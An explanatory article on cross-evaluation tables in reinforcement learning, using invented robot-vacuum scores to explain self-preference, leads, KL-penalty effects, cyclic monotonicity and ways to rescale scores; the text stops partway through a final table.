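# Testing whether optimised policies score best on their own reward measure

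## What is tested when policies are scored on each other's reward measures?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns a task by trial and error, receiving a numerical score for each attempt. The program's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's policy turns sensor readings into wheel movements, while a language model, which produces text, has a policy that chooses the next word based on the words so far. Most policies today are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers bit by bit to raise the score, a process usually called optimisation.

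A reward measure, or "measure" for short, is the function that computes a policy's score. The right choice of measure is rarely obvious. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum wants it to clean the floor without breaking a vase. The robot has no sensor for this true objective, but it can record the area it has covered or the weight of the dust in its bin. A measure that stands in for an objective nobody can score directly is a proxy. Most objectives have several plausible proxies, which may well disagree.

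Developers of language models often score text with a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between responses. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compares three reward models by having each rank the same set of responses to a prompt, so each ranking covers 45 pairs of responses. UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Llama ranked the same response first twice as often as UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen did. All three are meant to reflect human preferences, but they were trained on different collections of human judgements.

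If a team trains one policy per reward measure, it can then score every policy on every measure, because a measure can score behaviour regardless of how the policy was trained. The resulting grid, called a cross-evaluation table, shows whether each policy outscores the others on the measure it was trained on.

The scores also depend on chance. A network usually starts training from random numbers, and much of the trial and error is random too. The computer generates all this randomness from one starting number, called the seed. A training run is one complete training of a policy from one seed. Two runs on the same measure with different seeds produce different policies, which sometimes get quite different scores, so a table with one run per measure is only one of many tables that could have resulted.

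### A table with invented numbers

The vacuum cleaner can be scored on three measures. Measure 1 is the floor area it covers in an hour, in square metres. Measure 2 is the dust in its bin at the end of that hour, in grams. Measure 3 is a rating between 0 and 1 from a network that predicts, from a photograph of the floor, how clean people would call it. The team trains policy 1 on measure 1, policy 2 on measure 2 and policy 3 on measure 3, then has each policy clean the same flats and averages the results. The numbers are made up.

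| | Measure 1: area (m²) | Measure 2: dust (g) | Measure 3: photo rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 46 | 18 | 0.58 |
| Policy 2 | 31 | 27 | 0.74 |
| Policy 3 | 35 | 21 | 0.69 |

F(i,j) is the mean score of policy i on measure j, so each row is a policy and each column is a measure. For example, F(2,1) is 31 because the policy that learned to collect dust covers 31 square metres when the team scores it on area. The diagonal entries F(1,1), F(2,2) and F(3,3) are the policies' scores on their own measures.

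In column 1, policy 1 covers 46 square metres, policy 2 covers 31 and policy 3 covers 35. F(1,1) is the largest entry, so policy 1 scores best on the measure it was trained on, which is called self-preference. Column 2 also shows self-preference, as policy 2 collects 27 grams and the other two collect 18 and 21. Column 3 does not, because policy 3 trained on the photo rating and reaches 0.69, while policy 2, which never received a photo rating during training, reaches 0.74.

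The lead puts a number on each of these results. It is a policy's own score minus the best score that any rival gets on the same measure, where a rival is any policy in the comparison that trained on a different measure:

lead of policy i = F(i,i) − the largest F(k,i) among all k other than i

On area, policy 1 leads its best rival, policy 3, by 46 − 35 = 11 square metres. Policy 2 leads its best rival by 27 − 21 = 6 grams. Policy 3's lead is 0.69 − 0.74 = −0.05, which is negative because a rival scored higher.

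A policy's lead depends on which other policies are in the comparison. Without policy 2, policy 3 would lead its column by 0.69 − 0.58 = 0.11, even though its behaviour would be unchanged. Adding policies can shrink a lead but never increase it, so a claim of self-preference is stronger when the comparison includes many other policies, some of them good.

### Why the comparison runs down a column

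The largest number in a policy's row doesn't show what that policy does best, because the numbers depend on the units. In row 3, the largest number is 35, for floor area, but only because the team recorded area in square metres and dust in grams. If they had recorded dust in milligrams, the 21 would be 21,000, and if they had recorded area in hectares, the 35 would be 0.0035. Either change would make the dust number larger than the area number, even though the robot had done nothing differently.

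Columns don't have this problem, because a change of units hits every entry in a column alike. Suppose the team replaces measure j by a new version that multiplies each score by a positive number a and then adds a constant b. Every F(i,j) becomes a·F(i,j) + b, and whichever policy was on top stays on top. In the lead the constant b cancels and the factor a remains:

(a·F(i,i) + b) − (a·F(k,i) + b) = a·(F(i,i) − F(k,i))

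Any such change therefore alters the size of a lead but not its sign. Policy 1's lead of 11 is in square metres and policy 2's lead of 6 is in grams, so we can't tell from those numbers which policy won more convincingly, and averaging them would be even worse.

Giving all measures the same range doesn't make scores within a row comparable either. One rating network may give mediocre work 0.9 while another almost never gives a score above 0.6. A policy that scores 0.8 on the first and 0.55 on the second could be unremarkable on the first and outstanding on the second. The only way to tell is to compare it with other policies on each measure, which means comparing scores within columns.

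In some similar tables, scores can be averaged along a row. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), a robot learning paper, trained eight simulated driving policies, each alongside a different model of how human drivers behave, and six policies for a robot that takes an object from a person's hand, each with a different model of the person. It then ran every policy against every evaluation model in its domain, for 100 episodes per pair in driving and 200 in the handover task, and took the average along each row as the policy's overall performance. The columns are different simulated people, and the kind of reward stays the same within a domain, so the average measures how well a policy does with an assortment of partners. When the columns are different reward measures, a row average would combine scores in different units.

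### Two terms that have other meanings

Since own scores sit on the diagonal of the table, some papers call the pattern "diagonal dominance". *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a study in which language models write new reward functions, uses the phrase this way. The term already had a different meaning in linear algebra, where a matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least as large, ignoring signs, as the sum of the other entries in its row. Row 2 of the vacuum table fails that test, because 27 is less than 31 + 0.74, yet policy 2 clearly has the highest score in its column. Column 1 fails the column version of the test, because 46 is less than 31 + 35, although policy 1 is 11 square metres ahead of its nearest rival. A ready-made diagonal-dominance check from a mathematics library therefore doesn't test whether each policy scores best on its own reward measure.

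"Self-preference" is the more misleading of the two terms because it has another meaning in a neighbouring field. Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers, and in that setting self-preference is the judge's unwanted bias towards text it wrote itself. In a cross-evaluation table, the word describes a relation between a measure and the policy trained on it. Measure 1 in the example is little more than a map with the visited squares filled in, so it cannot produce work or recognise whose work it is scoring. Policy 1 scores well on measure 1 because it was trained to do so.

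The two also require different evidence. To detect a biased judge, researchers need an outside standard of quality, such as questions with known answers, so that they can count how often the judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one. The column of scores is enough to show self-preference in a cross-evaluation table. Both can occur together. If the reward measure is a language-model judge and the policy began as a copy of that model, the policy might score highest in its column partly because the judge favours familiar phrasing, and the table alone could not separate that from the effect of training.

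### Where the table comes from

Scoring a whole population against itself predates its use with reward measures. Bolouri and colleagues credit coevolution research, particularly Rosin and Belew (1997) and Ficici and Pollack (1998), with using population-wide interaction matrices. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. In coevolution, what the candidates are scored against evolves too. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, begins with Hillis, who in 1990 evolved sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order) alongside a second population of test data. A network earned points for each test it sorted correctly, and a test earned points for each network that failed on it.

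Results from two populations like these fit naturally in a grid. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) defines the interaction matrix as having one row per test and one column per solution, with each cell recording whether the solution passed the test. The rows and columns are swapped compared with the vacuum table. A solution's column can validly be summed here because every cell counts the same thing.

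The credit to the two papers from the 1990s needs some qualification. Casas reports that Rosin and Belew, who worked on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, deliberately avoided playing every player against every opponent. To save computation, they tested each player against a sample of strong opponents, and they added a "hall of fame" that kept the best opponent from every past generation. Cartlidge and Bullock report in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (2004) that both papers used a plot that Cliff and Miller had proposed in 1995. Each shaded cell in the plot shows how the best individual of one generation did against the best opponent of the same generation or an earlier one. Its rows and columns are points in time.

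Cliff and Miller wanted contests against older opponents because a population can keep beating its current opponents without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can drift from rock to paper to scissors and back, winning at each turn. Only contests against older opponents can reveal this cycling, since scores against current opponents look good throughout. Cartlidge and Bullock show that even these contests can be hard to interpret, because irregular cycles and random drift may produce the same patchy pattern on the plot.

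A 2001 poker study by Noble and Watson, which Casas also reviews, is perhaps the work most similar to the column rule. They treated each opponent as a separate dimension of performance, so doing well against one did not simply cancel doing badly against another. A cross-evaluation table works in roughly the same way, with reward measures in place of opponents.

### Two questions for one table

Readers usually want to know from such a table whether optimisation worked and whether the reward measure is any good. These questions are easy to confuse because a policy that scores best on its own measure looks like a success on both counts.

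Yo and de Jong chose a problem with only 512 possible tests so that they could score every solution on all of them. The evolving population contained just 64 tests at a time, and the algorithm selected solutions by their scores on those 64. The researchers then correlated this working score with the average over all 512 tests. In a single run the correlation could drop below zero for some generations, which means that solutions with higher working scores, which selection favoured, tended to do worse on the full set.

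*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) addresses only the second question. The researchers compare how a learned reward function and a ground-truth one rank a large set of recorded behaviours. They considered finding the best policies under the learned function and scoring those under the true one, but decided against it, partly because training any policy in their environments takes substantial resources. They say they want a reward function that agrees with the true one, which they distinguish from one that can train policies. Their method requires a ground-truth function, which the owner of the vacuum cleaner doesn't have.

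The diagonal of the vacuum table mostly helps answer the first question. Policy 3's lead of −0.05 is a bad sign for its training, because policy 2 reached a photo rating of 0.74 with the same robot, while policy 3, which was trained on that rating, reached only 0.69. The nine entries provide much less evidence on the second question, because they are all proxy scores. Policy 2 would have the same 6-gram lead even if some of those grams were dry soil from a flowerpot it had knocked over. The photo rating might still be the best of the three guides to how clean the floor is, even though the policy trained on it didn't get the highest rating.

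## Must an optimised policy win on its own measure?

In the vacuum example, policy 3 lost its own column by 0.05. Perfect training would have ruled that out. Suppose policy i has the highest mean score on measure i of all the policies in some set, and the set also contains every rival in the table. Then

F(i,i) ≥ F(k,i) for every rival k,

because each rival belongs to the set and nothing in the set scores higher than policy i. The lead of policy i is therefore zero or more. This works for any measure, including a useless one. If a measure counted collisions with chair legs, the policy that perfect training produced on it would hit at least as many chair legs as any rival.

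The argument depends on the set of policies available to training, which includes only those the network can represent, given the robot's sensors and motors. If the team gave policy 2 a camera and policy 1 only a bump sensor, policy 2 might cover more floor than any policy without a camera could. It would then score highest in column 1 even if policy 1's training had been perfect.

A best policy also has to exist. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on what happens when training maximises an imperfect measure, use a geometric picture that shows why it does in tasks with finitely many states and actions. They describe a policy by a list of frequencies, one for each action in each state. A visit at step t has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count for less. To get the policy's score, they multiply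 each frequency by the reward for that action in that state and add the results. The possible lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a policy that never randomises. Each measure corresponds to a direction through this solid in which the score rises at a constant rate, so some corner has the highest score.

An optimised policy can still tie with one optimised on a different measure, because two measures may point in different directions and have the same best corner. In a flat with evenly spread dust, for example, the route that covers the most floor might also pick up the most dust, so perfect training on either measure could produce the same policy. The two measures might still rank worse policies differently. Karwowski and colleagues prove that two measures put all policies in the same order exactly when they point in the same direction within the solid,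 which is a much stronger condition than having the same best corner. Policies that behave differently can also tie, because a measure may give its top score to a whole edge or face of the solid.

### How far a nearly optimal policy can lose

Real training rarely reaches the best policy. Let M be the highest possible score on measure i, and suppose policy i comes within e of it, so F(i,i) ≥ M − e. No rival can exceed M, so F(k,i) ≤ M. Subtracting gives

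F(i,i) − F(k,i) ≥ −e.

A policy within e of the optimum can therefore lose by at most e.

Policy 3 loses on its own measure, with a photo rating 0.05 below policy 2's 0.74. If the ratings are exact means, and training maximised the same rating that the table reports, policy 3 is at least 0.05 short of the best possible rating. The shortfall may be much larger, since policy 2's rating may not be the highest possible. If the ratings come from only a few flats, though, a gap this small could be due to chance.

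A win gives no such bound. Policy 1 leads by 11 square metres with a score of 46, but if the robot could reach 90 square metres of floor in an hour, policy 1 would be 44 square metres short of the optimum.

The difference between the measures limits how large a lead can be. John Wentworth made the relevant argument in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that introduced the paper. If an approximation stays within ε of a true utility everywhere, then maximising the approximation gives a true utility within 2ε of the best possible. The same reasoning applies to two reward measures in the same units. If no policy's scores on measures 1 and 2 differ by more than d, and policy 2 is optimal on measure 2, then

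F(2,1) ≥ F(2,2) − d ≥ F(1,2) − d ≥ F(1,1) − 2d.

So on its own measure, policy 1 can outscore policy 2 by at most 2d, however well it is trained. If policy 1 falls more than 2d short of its optimum, it scores below policy 2. When the measures agree closely, d is small, so ordinary imperfections in training are likely to produce this result.

Wentworth stresses that the approximation has to hold everywhere, and measures that differ only slightly at each step can still differ a lot in total. Another commenter gives the bound for discounted rewards as 2/(1−γ) times the largest difference in any state, and calls it "horrible". With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 200, so even if the rewards never differ by more than 0.01 per step, the bound still allows a lead of up to 2.

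### Defeats that come from weak training

The simplest cause is limited training time. In Habitats, every new policy trains for a fixed amount of time, and Bolouri and colleagues point out that a policy trained on another reward may therefore do better on reward i than policy i does. They discard any reward on which another policy outscores the reward's own, and in one run a single generalist displaced several specialists this way. For the vacuum cleaner, an hour of practice might be enough to learn a dust-collecting route but too little to learn an efficient way to cover the whole floor. The policy trained to collect dust might then cover more floor than the policy trained to cover it.

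Poor exploration is a different problem, because a longer training budget may not solve it. Suppose the bedroom door is ajar and the robot has to push it open. The first few attempts waste time and reduce the area covered, so a policy trained on area learns to stay in the living room. The bedroom is very dusty, so a policy trained on dust gets a large reward from one lucky push, and training reinforces the behaviour. The policy trained on dust then cleans both rooms and covers more area than the one trained on area.

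A rival's measure may also give denser guidance towards the same behaviour. Suppose measure A pays 1 point when the robot reaches its charging dock and nothing before that. Measure B adds a bonus at each step:

γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where Φ is higher for places nearer the dock. The discussion under the *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* post cites a proof by Ng and colleagues that adding such a bonus never changes which policy is best. When the discounted bonuses are added up, each Φ cancels against the next, which leaves only a term for the starting position that is the same for every policy (provided Φ is zero once the attempt ends). Perfect training on A and B should therefore produce a tie. In practice, a robot that starts with random movements may never reach the dock while training on A, so every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to work with. Training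 on B gets a signal at every step, and policy B could easily win column A.

This could happen in Habitats. It instructs its reward-writing language model to favour simple, sparse rewards, such as 1 for progress towards a goal and 0 otherwise, and to use finer guidance only when necessary.

In all these cases the rival scores higher on measure i than policy i does, so the team can continue training the rival's network on measure i. If the score rises further, neither policy had reached the optimum.

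### Defeats when training worked

A policy can also lose because training maximised something other than the number in the table. Discounting often causes this. Bolouri and colleagues discount rewards in training but report total undiscounted reward in the evaluation. With γ = 0.9, a policy that collects 5 grams of dust immediately gets a training score of 5, while one that collects 10 grams ten steps later gets 10 × 0.9^10, or about 3.5. The 5-gram policy is therefore the correct result of training, but it scores 5 in the table and the other policy scores 10.

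Test conditions may also differ from training conditions. In the Card Sandbox, a Habitats environment where a policy moves playing cards between a deck, a hand and a table, training attempts last up to 500 steps but evaluation stops at 100. A hypothetical policy that spends 120 steps arranging cards and then earns 1 point per step would get 380 points in 500 steps, beating a rival that earns half a point per step throughout and gets 250. Over 100 steps, the first policy would score 0 and the rival 50. The other environments use 1,000 steps for both training and evaluation, so they avoid this mismatch.

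Some training methods reward a policy for randomness as well as for its score on the measure. In one of the methods that Karwowski and colleagues test, the objective is the reward plus α times the entropy of the policy's choices, which is higher when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. A smaller α produces a higher score on the reward itself, so a policy trained with a large α can be optimal for the combined objective and still score lower on its own reward than another policy trained with a small α.

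Designers may deliberately accept a lower score. Karwowski and colleagues propose an early-stopping method for cases where the true objective is unknown but lies within a known angle of the measure. The method stops training as soon as a further step could reduce some objective within that angle. They acknowledge in their blog post that this can give up quite a lot of reward, so a policy trained this way might well not score best on its own measure, even when the method works as intended.

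### A penalty for moving away from the starting policy

Language-model developers commonly use a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training begins from a starting policy that already writes fluent text, and the developers subtract a cost for moving away from it, partly because a reward model's scores become less reliable on unfamiliar text. To measure the distance K(i), they sample outputs from policy i, divide each output's probability under policy i by its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. K(i) is zero if the two policies are identical. Training then maximises

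F(i,i) − b·K(i),

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The cross-evaluation table usually shows F alone.

In the following example b = 1, and no other policy does better on either penalised objective. The numbers are again invented.

| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Distance K | Measure 1 minus penalty | Measure 2 minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Policy 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 3 | 2.5 | 7 |

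Each policy is optimal for the objective it was trained on, with policy 1 ahead by 4 to 2.5 on its objective and policy 2 ahead by 7 to 5 on its own. Yet policy 1 scores lower than policy 2 on measure 1, the reward measure it was trained on, by 5 to 5.5. Under policy 1's objective, policy 2's extra distance from the starting policy would subtract 2 points, which is more than its half-point gain on measure 1.

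The size of such a defeat has a limit. Since policy i is optimal after the penalty,

F(k,i) − F(i,i) ≤ b·(K(k) − K(i)).

In the example, 0.5 is well below 2. A team that has recorded the distances can check every defeat this way. In particular, if policy i loses to a rival that stayed closer to the starting policy, the penalty can't be the reason.

### What still holds with a penalty

Even without the distances, the table has to satisfy a weaker condition. Each policy is at least as good as the other on its own penalised objective:

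F(1,1) − b·K(1) ≥ F(2,1) − b·K(2)

F(2,2) − b·K(2) ≥ F(1,2) − b·K(1)

When the two lines are added, both penalties appear on both sides and cancel:

F(1,1) + F(2,2) ≥ F(1,2) + F(2,1)

The example gives 15 on the left and 11.5 on the right. Policy 2 outscores policy 1 by 4 points on measure 2 but by only half a point on measure 1. Trade economists would say that policy 1 has a comparative advantage on measure 1. The penalty can remove a policy's absolute lead on its own measure, but it can't reverse this comparative advantage if both policies are optimal.

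Adding scores from different columns would normally make no sense, because they are in different units. It works here because training weighed both measures against the same penalty at the same b, so the rewards must have the same scale as they had in training. Suppose someone multiplies measure 1 by 10 afterwards. The left side becomes 50 + 10 = 60 and the right side 6 + 55 = 61, and the test now fails although the policies haven't changed. If the two training runs used different penalty strengths, b₁ and b₂, each column's difference has to be divided by its own b:

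(F(1,1) − F(2,1))/b₁ + (F(2,2) − F(1,2))/b₂ ≥ 0

For the rescaled measure the matching b₁ is 10, which gives −0.5 + 4 = 3.5, the same margin as before.

When training is imperfect, the sum condition can fail by at most the two policies' combined shortfall on their penalised objectives. If it fails by 2 points, their combined shortfall is therefore at least 2, though this doesn't show how far each policy fell short.

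Larger groups of policies need more than pairwise checks. Here is an invented table with three policies that trained with the same b:

| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Policy 2 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Policy 3 | 7 | 12 | 10 |

Every pair passes, because 10 + 10 is more than 12 + 7. But policy 2 beats policy 1 by 2 points on measure 1, and a penalty can only explain that if policy 2's penalty is at least 2 points higher than policy 1's. Policy 3's penalty would also have to be at least 2 points higher than policy 2's, and policy 1's at least 2 points higher than policy 3's. Policy 1's penalty would then have to be at least 6 points higher than itself, which is impossible. At least one of the three policies must have fallen short of its penalised optimum.

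The general rule comes from adding the optimality inequalities around any cycle of policies. For the cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, it is

F(1,1) + F(2,2) + F(3,3) ≥ F(2,1) + F(3,2) + F(1,3),

and the table fails it, with 30 on the left and 36 on the right. This property is called cyclic monotonicity. Any way of matching policies to measures one to one breaks up into separate cycles, so a table passes all the cycle tests exactly when the matching used in training has the highest total of all possible matchings. Ten policies have more than 3.6 million matchings, but standard algorithms for the assignment problem find the best one without listing them all.

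### The same inequalities in economics

Economists met this condition in the theory of pricing. A seller offers several bundles of goods and wants each type of buyer to choose the bundle meant for that type. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, writes the requirement as

b_i(y_i) − p_i ≥ b_i(y_j) − p_j,

where b_i(y) is the value of bundle y to a buyer of type i and p_i is the price of the bundle meant for that type. If policies replace bundles, reward measures replace types of buyer, and KL penalties replace prices, this is the penalised inequality. The price of a bundle is the same for every buyer, just as a policy's distance from the starting policy is the same on every measure.

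Rochet's earlier paper, *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987), proved that suitable prices exist exactly when every cycle passes. Adding inequalities, as above, shows that every cycle passes if such prices exist. The converse is harder to prove. It implies that if a table passes every cycle test, some set of penalties would make each policy the best in the table on its own penalised objective. Those penalties need not match the actual KL distances, so the training may still have fallen short. Rochet's theorem is about buyers and prices, and applying it to KL penalties relies on the two problems having the same algebra.

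Checking pairs is enough in some pricing problems. Rochet cites a result by Saks and Yu (2005) for problems with finitely many outcomes and a convex set of buyer types, meaning that any blend of two types is also a type. A few separate reward measures don't form a convex set, so the three-policy table can pass every pairwise test and still fail.

Rochet's theorem extends one by Rockafellar in convex analysis. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses Rockafellar's version, in which a collection of vectors can be the slopes of one convex function exactly when it is cyclically monotone. This applies to policies because the best attainable score is a convex function of the reward measure, and the best policy's list of frequencies gives that function's slope.

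The closest work on policies themselves is about inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) studies a decision maker who gathers noisy observations and chooses when to stop. The cost of stopping, such as the penalty for a wrong decision, differs between environments, while the cost of gathering observations stays the same, much as a KL penalty does across measures. An observer sees one strategy per environment and asks whether any set of stopping costs would make each strategy's total cost in its own environment no higher than that of any other observed strategy. This is the column rule with costs instead of scores, except that the observer must infer the costs, while a team with a cross-evaluation table already knows its measures. Pattanayak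 and Krishnamurthy note that the observer can compare a strategy only with the others it has seen, although infinitely many more are possible. A cross-evaluation table is similarly limited to comparing the policies it includes.

Firms offer a simpler comparison, without a penalty. *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis* (Varian, 1984) shows how to test whether a firm's recorded choices are consistent with maximising profit. The production plan the firm chose at each date must earn at least as much at that date's prices as its plans from other dates would have earned. Each date's prices work like a reward measure and each plan like a policy, so the test checks whether every plan scores at least as well on its own measure as the other plans do.

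Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, considered exact optimisation an implausible standard. He proposed measuring each violation by the extra profit the firm could have made, as a percentage of its actual profit, and suggested 5 per cent as a reasonable threshold. By that formula, policy 3's shortfall is 0.74/0.69 − 1, or about 7 per cent. But many reward measures lack the natural zero that profit has. If the team added 1 to every photo rating, the same shortfall would shrink to about 3 per cent, so the threshold would be arbitrary for most reward measures.

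Varian's advice on looking for patterns among the violations carries over better. If a firm would usually have done better with plans it adopted later, he suggests that it may have since learned or gained new technology that made those plans possible. When most violations involve one firm in a group, that firm may lack the technology the others have. Similarly, if recently trained policies keep beating older ones on the older policies' own reward measures, the team may have improved its training method between runs. If one policy accounts for most of the defeats, its training budget and settings are the obvious things to check.

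## How is a cross-evaluation run and summarised?

Before training anything, the vacuum cleaner team must decide which measures and policies the table will contain. For each measure, the team fixes the code or network weights, any discounting, and the length of an episode (one attempt at the task, here an hour of cleaning). Listing the policies in advance stops the team from dropping a strong rival policy after seeing the scores.

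The team then trains one policy per measure, repeats this with several seeds, and gives every run the same budget. An equal budget isn't always easy to define. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching household tasks to a simulated humanoid robot. Methods that learned by acting in the simulator got 101,000 interactions with it, while a method that learned only from recorded data got 101,000 updates to its network. The researchers point out that interactions and updates are different units. If every policy learns by the same method, the team can count simulator steps. It should also put the same effort into tuning each policy, since twenty attempts at policy 1 and two at policy 2 would favour policy 1 across the whole table.

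### Which version of each policy to score

Training software usually saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals. Each checkpoint is a slightly different policy, so the team needs a rule for choosing one. Many implementations return the last checkpoint, although *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is not guaranteed to be the best policy the run reached.

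Scoring every checkpoint on the test episodes and reporting the best tends to overstate the success rate. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints that all truly succeed half the time, and the team tests each on 100 episodes. Each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 will on average be about 9 points too high. Reporting the best checkpoint can also change which method ranks first. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, moving a plate between racks, the imitation-learning method ACT had the highest peak among the methods with three runs, but another method, Diffusion Policy, was ahead on the average of the last five checkpoints, the measure they had chosen for their main results.

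In a cross-evaluation table, this error biases the results towards self-preference. If the team picks the version of policy 1 that covered the most floor in the test flats, F(1,1) includes whatever luck that version had. The team didn't pick policies 2 and 3 by floor area, so their scores in column 1 get no such boost and policy 1's lead is too large.

The team can avoid this by choosing checkpoints on separate episodes. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) used this approach for language-model agents that work in a computer terminal, picking the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and keeping the benchmark scores for the final report. For policy i, the validation score should be the policy's own reward measure, because choosing by another measure would partly optimise the policy for that other measure.

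How much checkpoint selection raises scores varies between studies. In *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a benchmark for steering ships, choosing checkpoints on the test data raised scores by only 0.13 percentage points on average and 0.32 at most. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of language-model training, taking peak checkpoints instead of stopping every run at the same budget added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the new methods. The main leads remained, but several leads of less than a point reversed. A fixed rule for choosing checkpoints therefore matters most when the policies' scores are close.

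### The same episodes for every policy

Some flats are dustier than others. If policy 2 happens to clean the dusty ones, it will collect more dust than its rivals even if it is no better at finding it. Having all the policies clean the same flats removes this advantage and also makes the difference between their scores less noisy. For two policies A and B, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B),

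where the covariance is positive if both policies tend to collect more dust in the same flats. Suppose each policy's haul varies from flat to flat with a standard deviation of 10 grams, and the correlation between the two is 0.9. With ten different flats for each policy, the average difference has a standard error of about 4.5 grams. With the same ten flats for both, it falls to 1.4 grams, so a 6-gram lead is much easier to tell from noise.

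Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. *DC-Ada* (2026), which applies it to teams of robots, notes that it reduces variance only when the two policies' scores have positive covariance, which is typical when one policy is a small variation on the other. Policies trained on very different measures may have less in common, so the benefit could be smaller. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) extends the pairing to training by starting both runs from the same seed.

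Reusing a seed doesn't always reproduce an episode. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting a used simulator with the same seed started the robot in a slightly different state than a fresh simulator did, and the difference had roughly doubled after 50 steps. They got exactly matching episodes only after also restoring the internal state of the robot's walking controller.

The measures depend only on behaviour, so the team can record each policy once and compute its entire row from the recordings. With three policies, three measures and 50 flats, this takes 150 hours of cleaning instead of 450. Every score in a policy's row is then based on the same behaviour.

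### Two extra rows and a raw table

The table should also include a policy that acts at random. If policies 1, 2 and 3 covered 4, 3 and 2 square metres, policy 1 would show self-preference, but a robot that moved at random might cover 6. Trained policies sometimes score worse than random ones. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tested learning algorithms on very small tasks. In one task, every step took a point off the score, so the best move was to end the episode at once. Policies trained with two implementations of an imitation-learning algorithm tended to keep the episode going and scored worse than random.

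If training begins from a competent policy, that starting policy is worth including as its own row. Beating a random policy may prove little, since a language model that picks words at random writes gibberish. Including the starting policy also helps show where a lead comes from. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's factory program, from which all three policies began, already covered 45 square metres. Policy 1, at 46, would then have gained only one square metre, and most of its 11-square-metre lead would come from the other two policies covering less floor after training on dust and photo ratings.

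The team should publish this table in its original units before rescaling it, since readers can rescale raw scores but can't recover them from rescaled ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows a similar rule, comparing models on a single benchmark by its native scores and rescaling only when it combines benchmarks.

### Three ways to rescale a column

A team that wants to compare or average leads across measures has to put the columns on a common scale. The simplest method uses the lowest and highest scores in the column:

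(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. *TML-Bench* (2026) ranks data-science agents on this scale, and Bolouri and colleagues use it in Habitats.

With only two policies, the method always returns 0 and 1, so the rescaled scores don't show the size of the lead. If one policy covers 46 square metres and the other covers 10, the scores are 36/36 = 1 and 0/36 = 0. If the other covers 45.9 instead, the scores are still 0.1/0.1 = 1 and 0/0.1 = 0.

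With three or more policies, rescaling keeps some of that information, but the rescaled lead depends on the worst policy in the table. Policy 1's lead on area becomes 11/(46 − 31) ≈ 0.73. If the team adds a random policy that covers 6 square metres, the lead falls to 11/(46 − 6) ≈ 0.28, although neither policy 1 nor its best rival has changed.

Another method takes its reference points from outside the comparison:

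(score − random policy's score) / (best policy's score − random policy's score)

A score of 0 now means no better than random, and 1 means as good as the best policy. Freire and colleagues report their results on this scale. The scale works well if someone can compute the best possible score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues computed it for small grid worlds where a van makes deliveries in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), and counted scores above 0.9 on their version of the scale as near optimal.

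For harder tasks, researchers usually have to use the best score anyone has reported. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its "optimal" scores from earlier work. Its scale runs from −289 to 10,574 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and from 19 to 3,226 for the one-legged Hopper. A lead of 1,000 points therefore becomes 0.09 in HalfCheetah and 0.31 in Hopper. A new policy can beat the upper reference and score above 1. Beam's developers, who use two reference models in the same way, keep such values rather than capping them at 1. They also replace the upper reference as stronger models appear, and warn that their combined scores are comparable only when the references are the same.

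This scale exaggerates small differences when random behaviour scores nearly as well as the best policy. If a measure rewards the vacuum cleaner for not bumping into furniture, a robot that jitters in the middle of the room might score 0.97 when the best possible score is 0.99. Rescaling would then turn a trivial lead of 0.01 into 0.5.

The remaining method counts in standard deviations of the starting policy:

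(score − starting policy's mean) / starting policy's standard deviation

Scaling scores by the starting policy's mean and standard deviation doesn't require a best policy for reference. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on policies that exploit flawed reward measures, uses a similar scale in a theorem about how much a policy improves on its base policy. The mean and standard deviation have to stay fixed, or the scale would shift as the policies improved. *Dream2Reward* (2026), a robotics paper, does this for training rewards by estimating both figures once, from data that exist before optimisation starts. However, a very consistent starting policy has a small standard deviation, which makes even small leads look large.

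To compare the three methods on the vacuum table, suppose that a random policy scores 6 square metres, 3 grams and 0.40, that the best known policies score 56, 33 and 0.90, and that the starting policy's scores vary from flat to flat with standard deviations of 5, 4 and 0.1. The leads are then:

| | Policy 1 on area | Policy 2 on dust | Policy 3 on photo rating |
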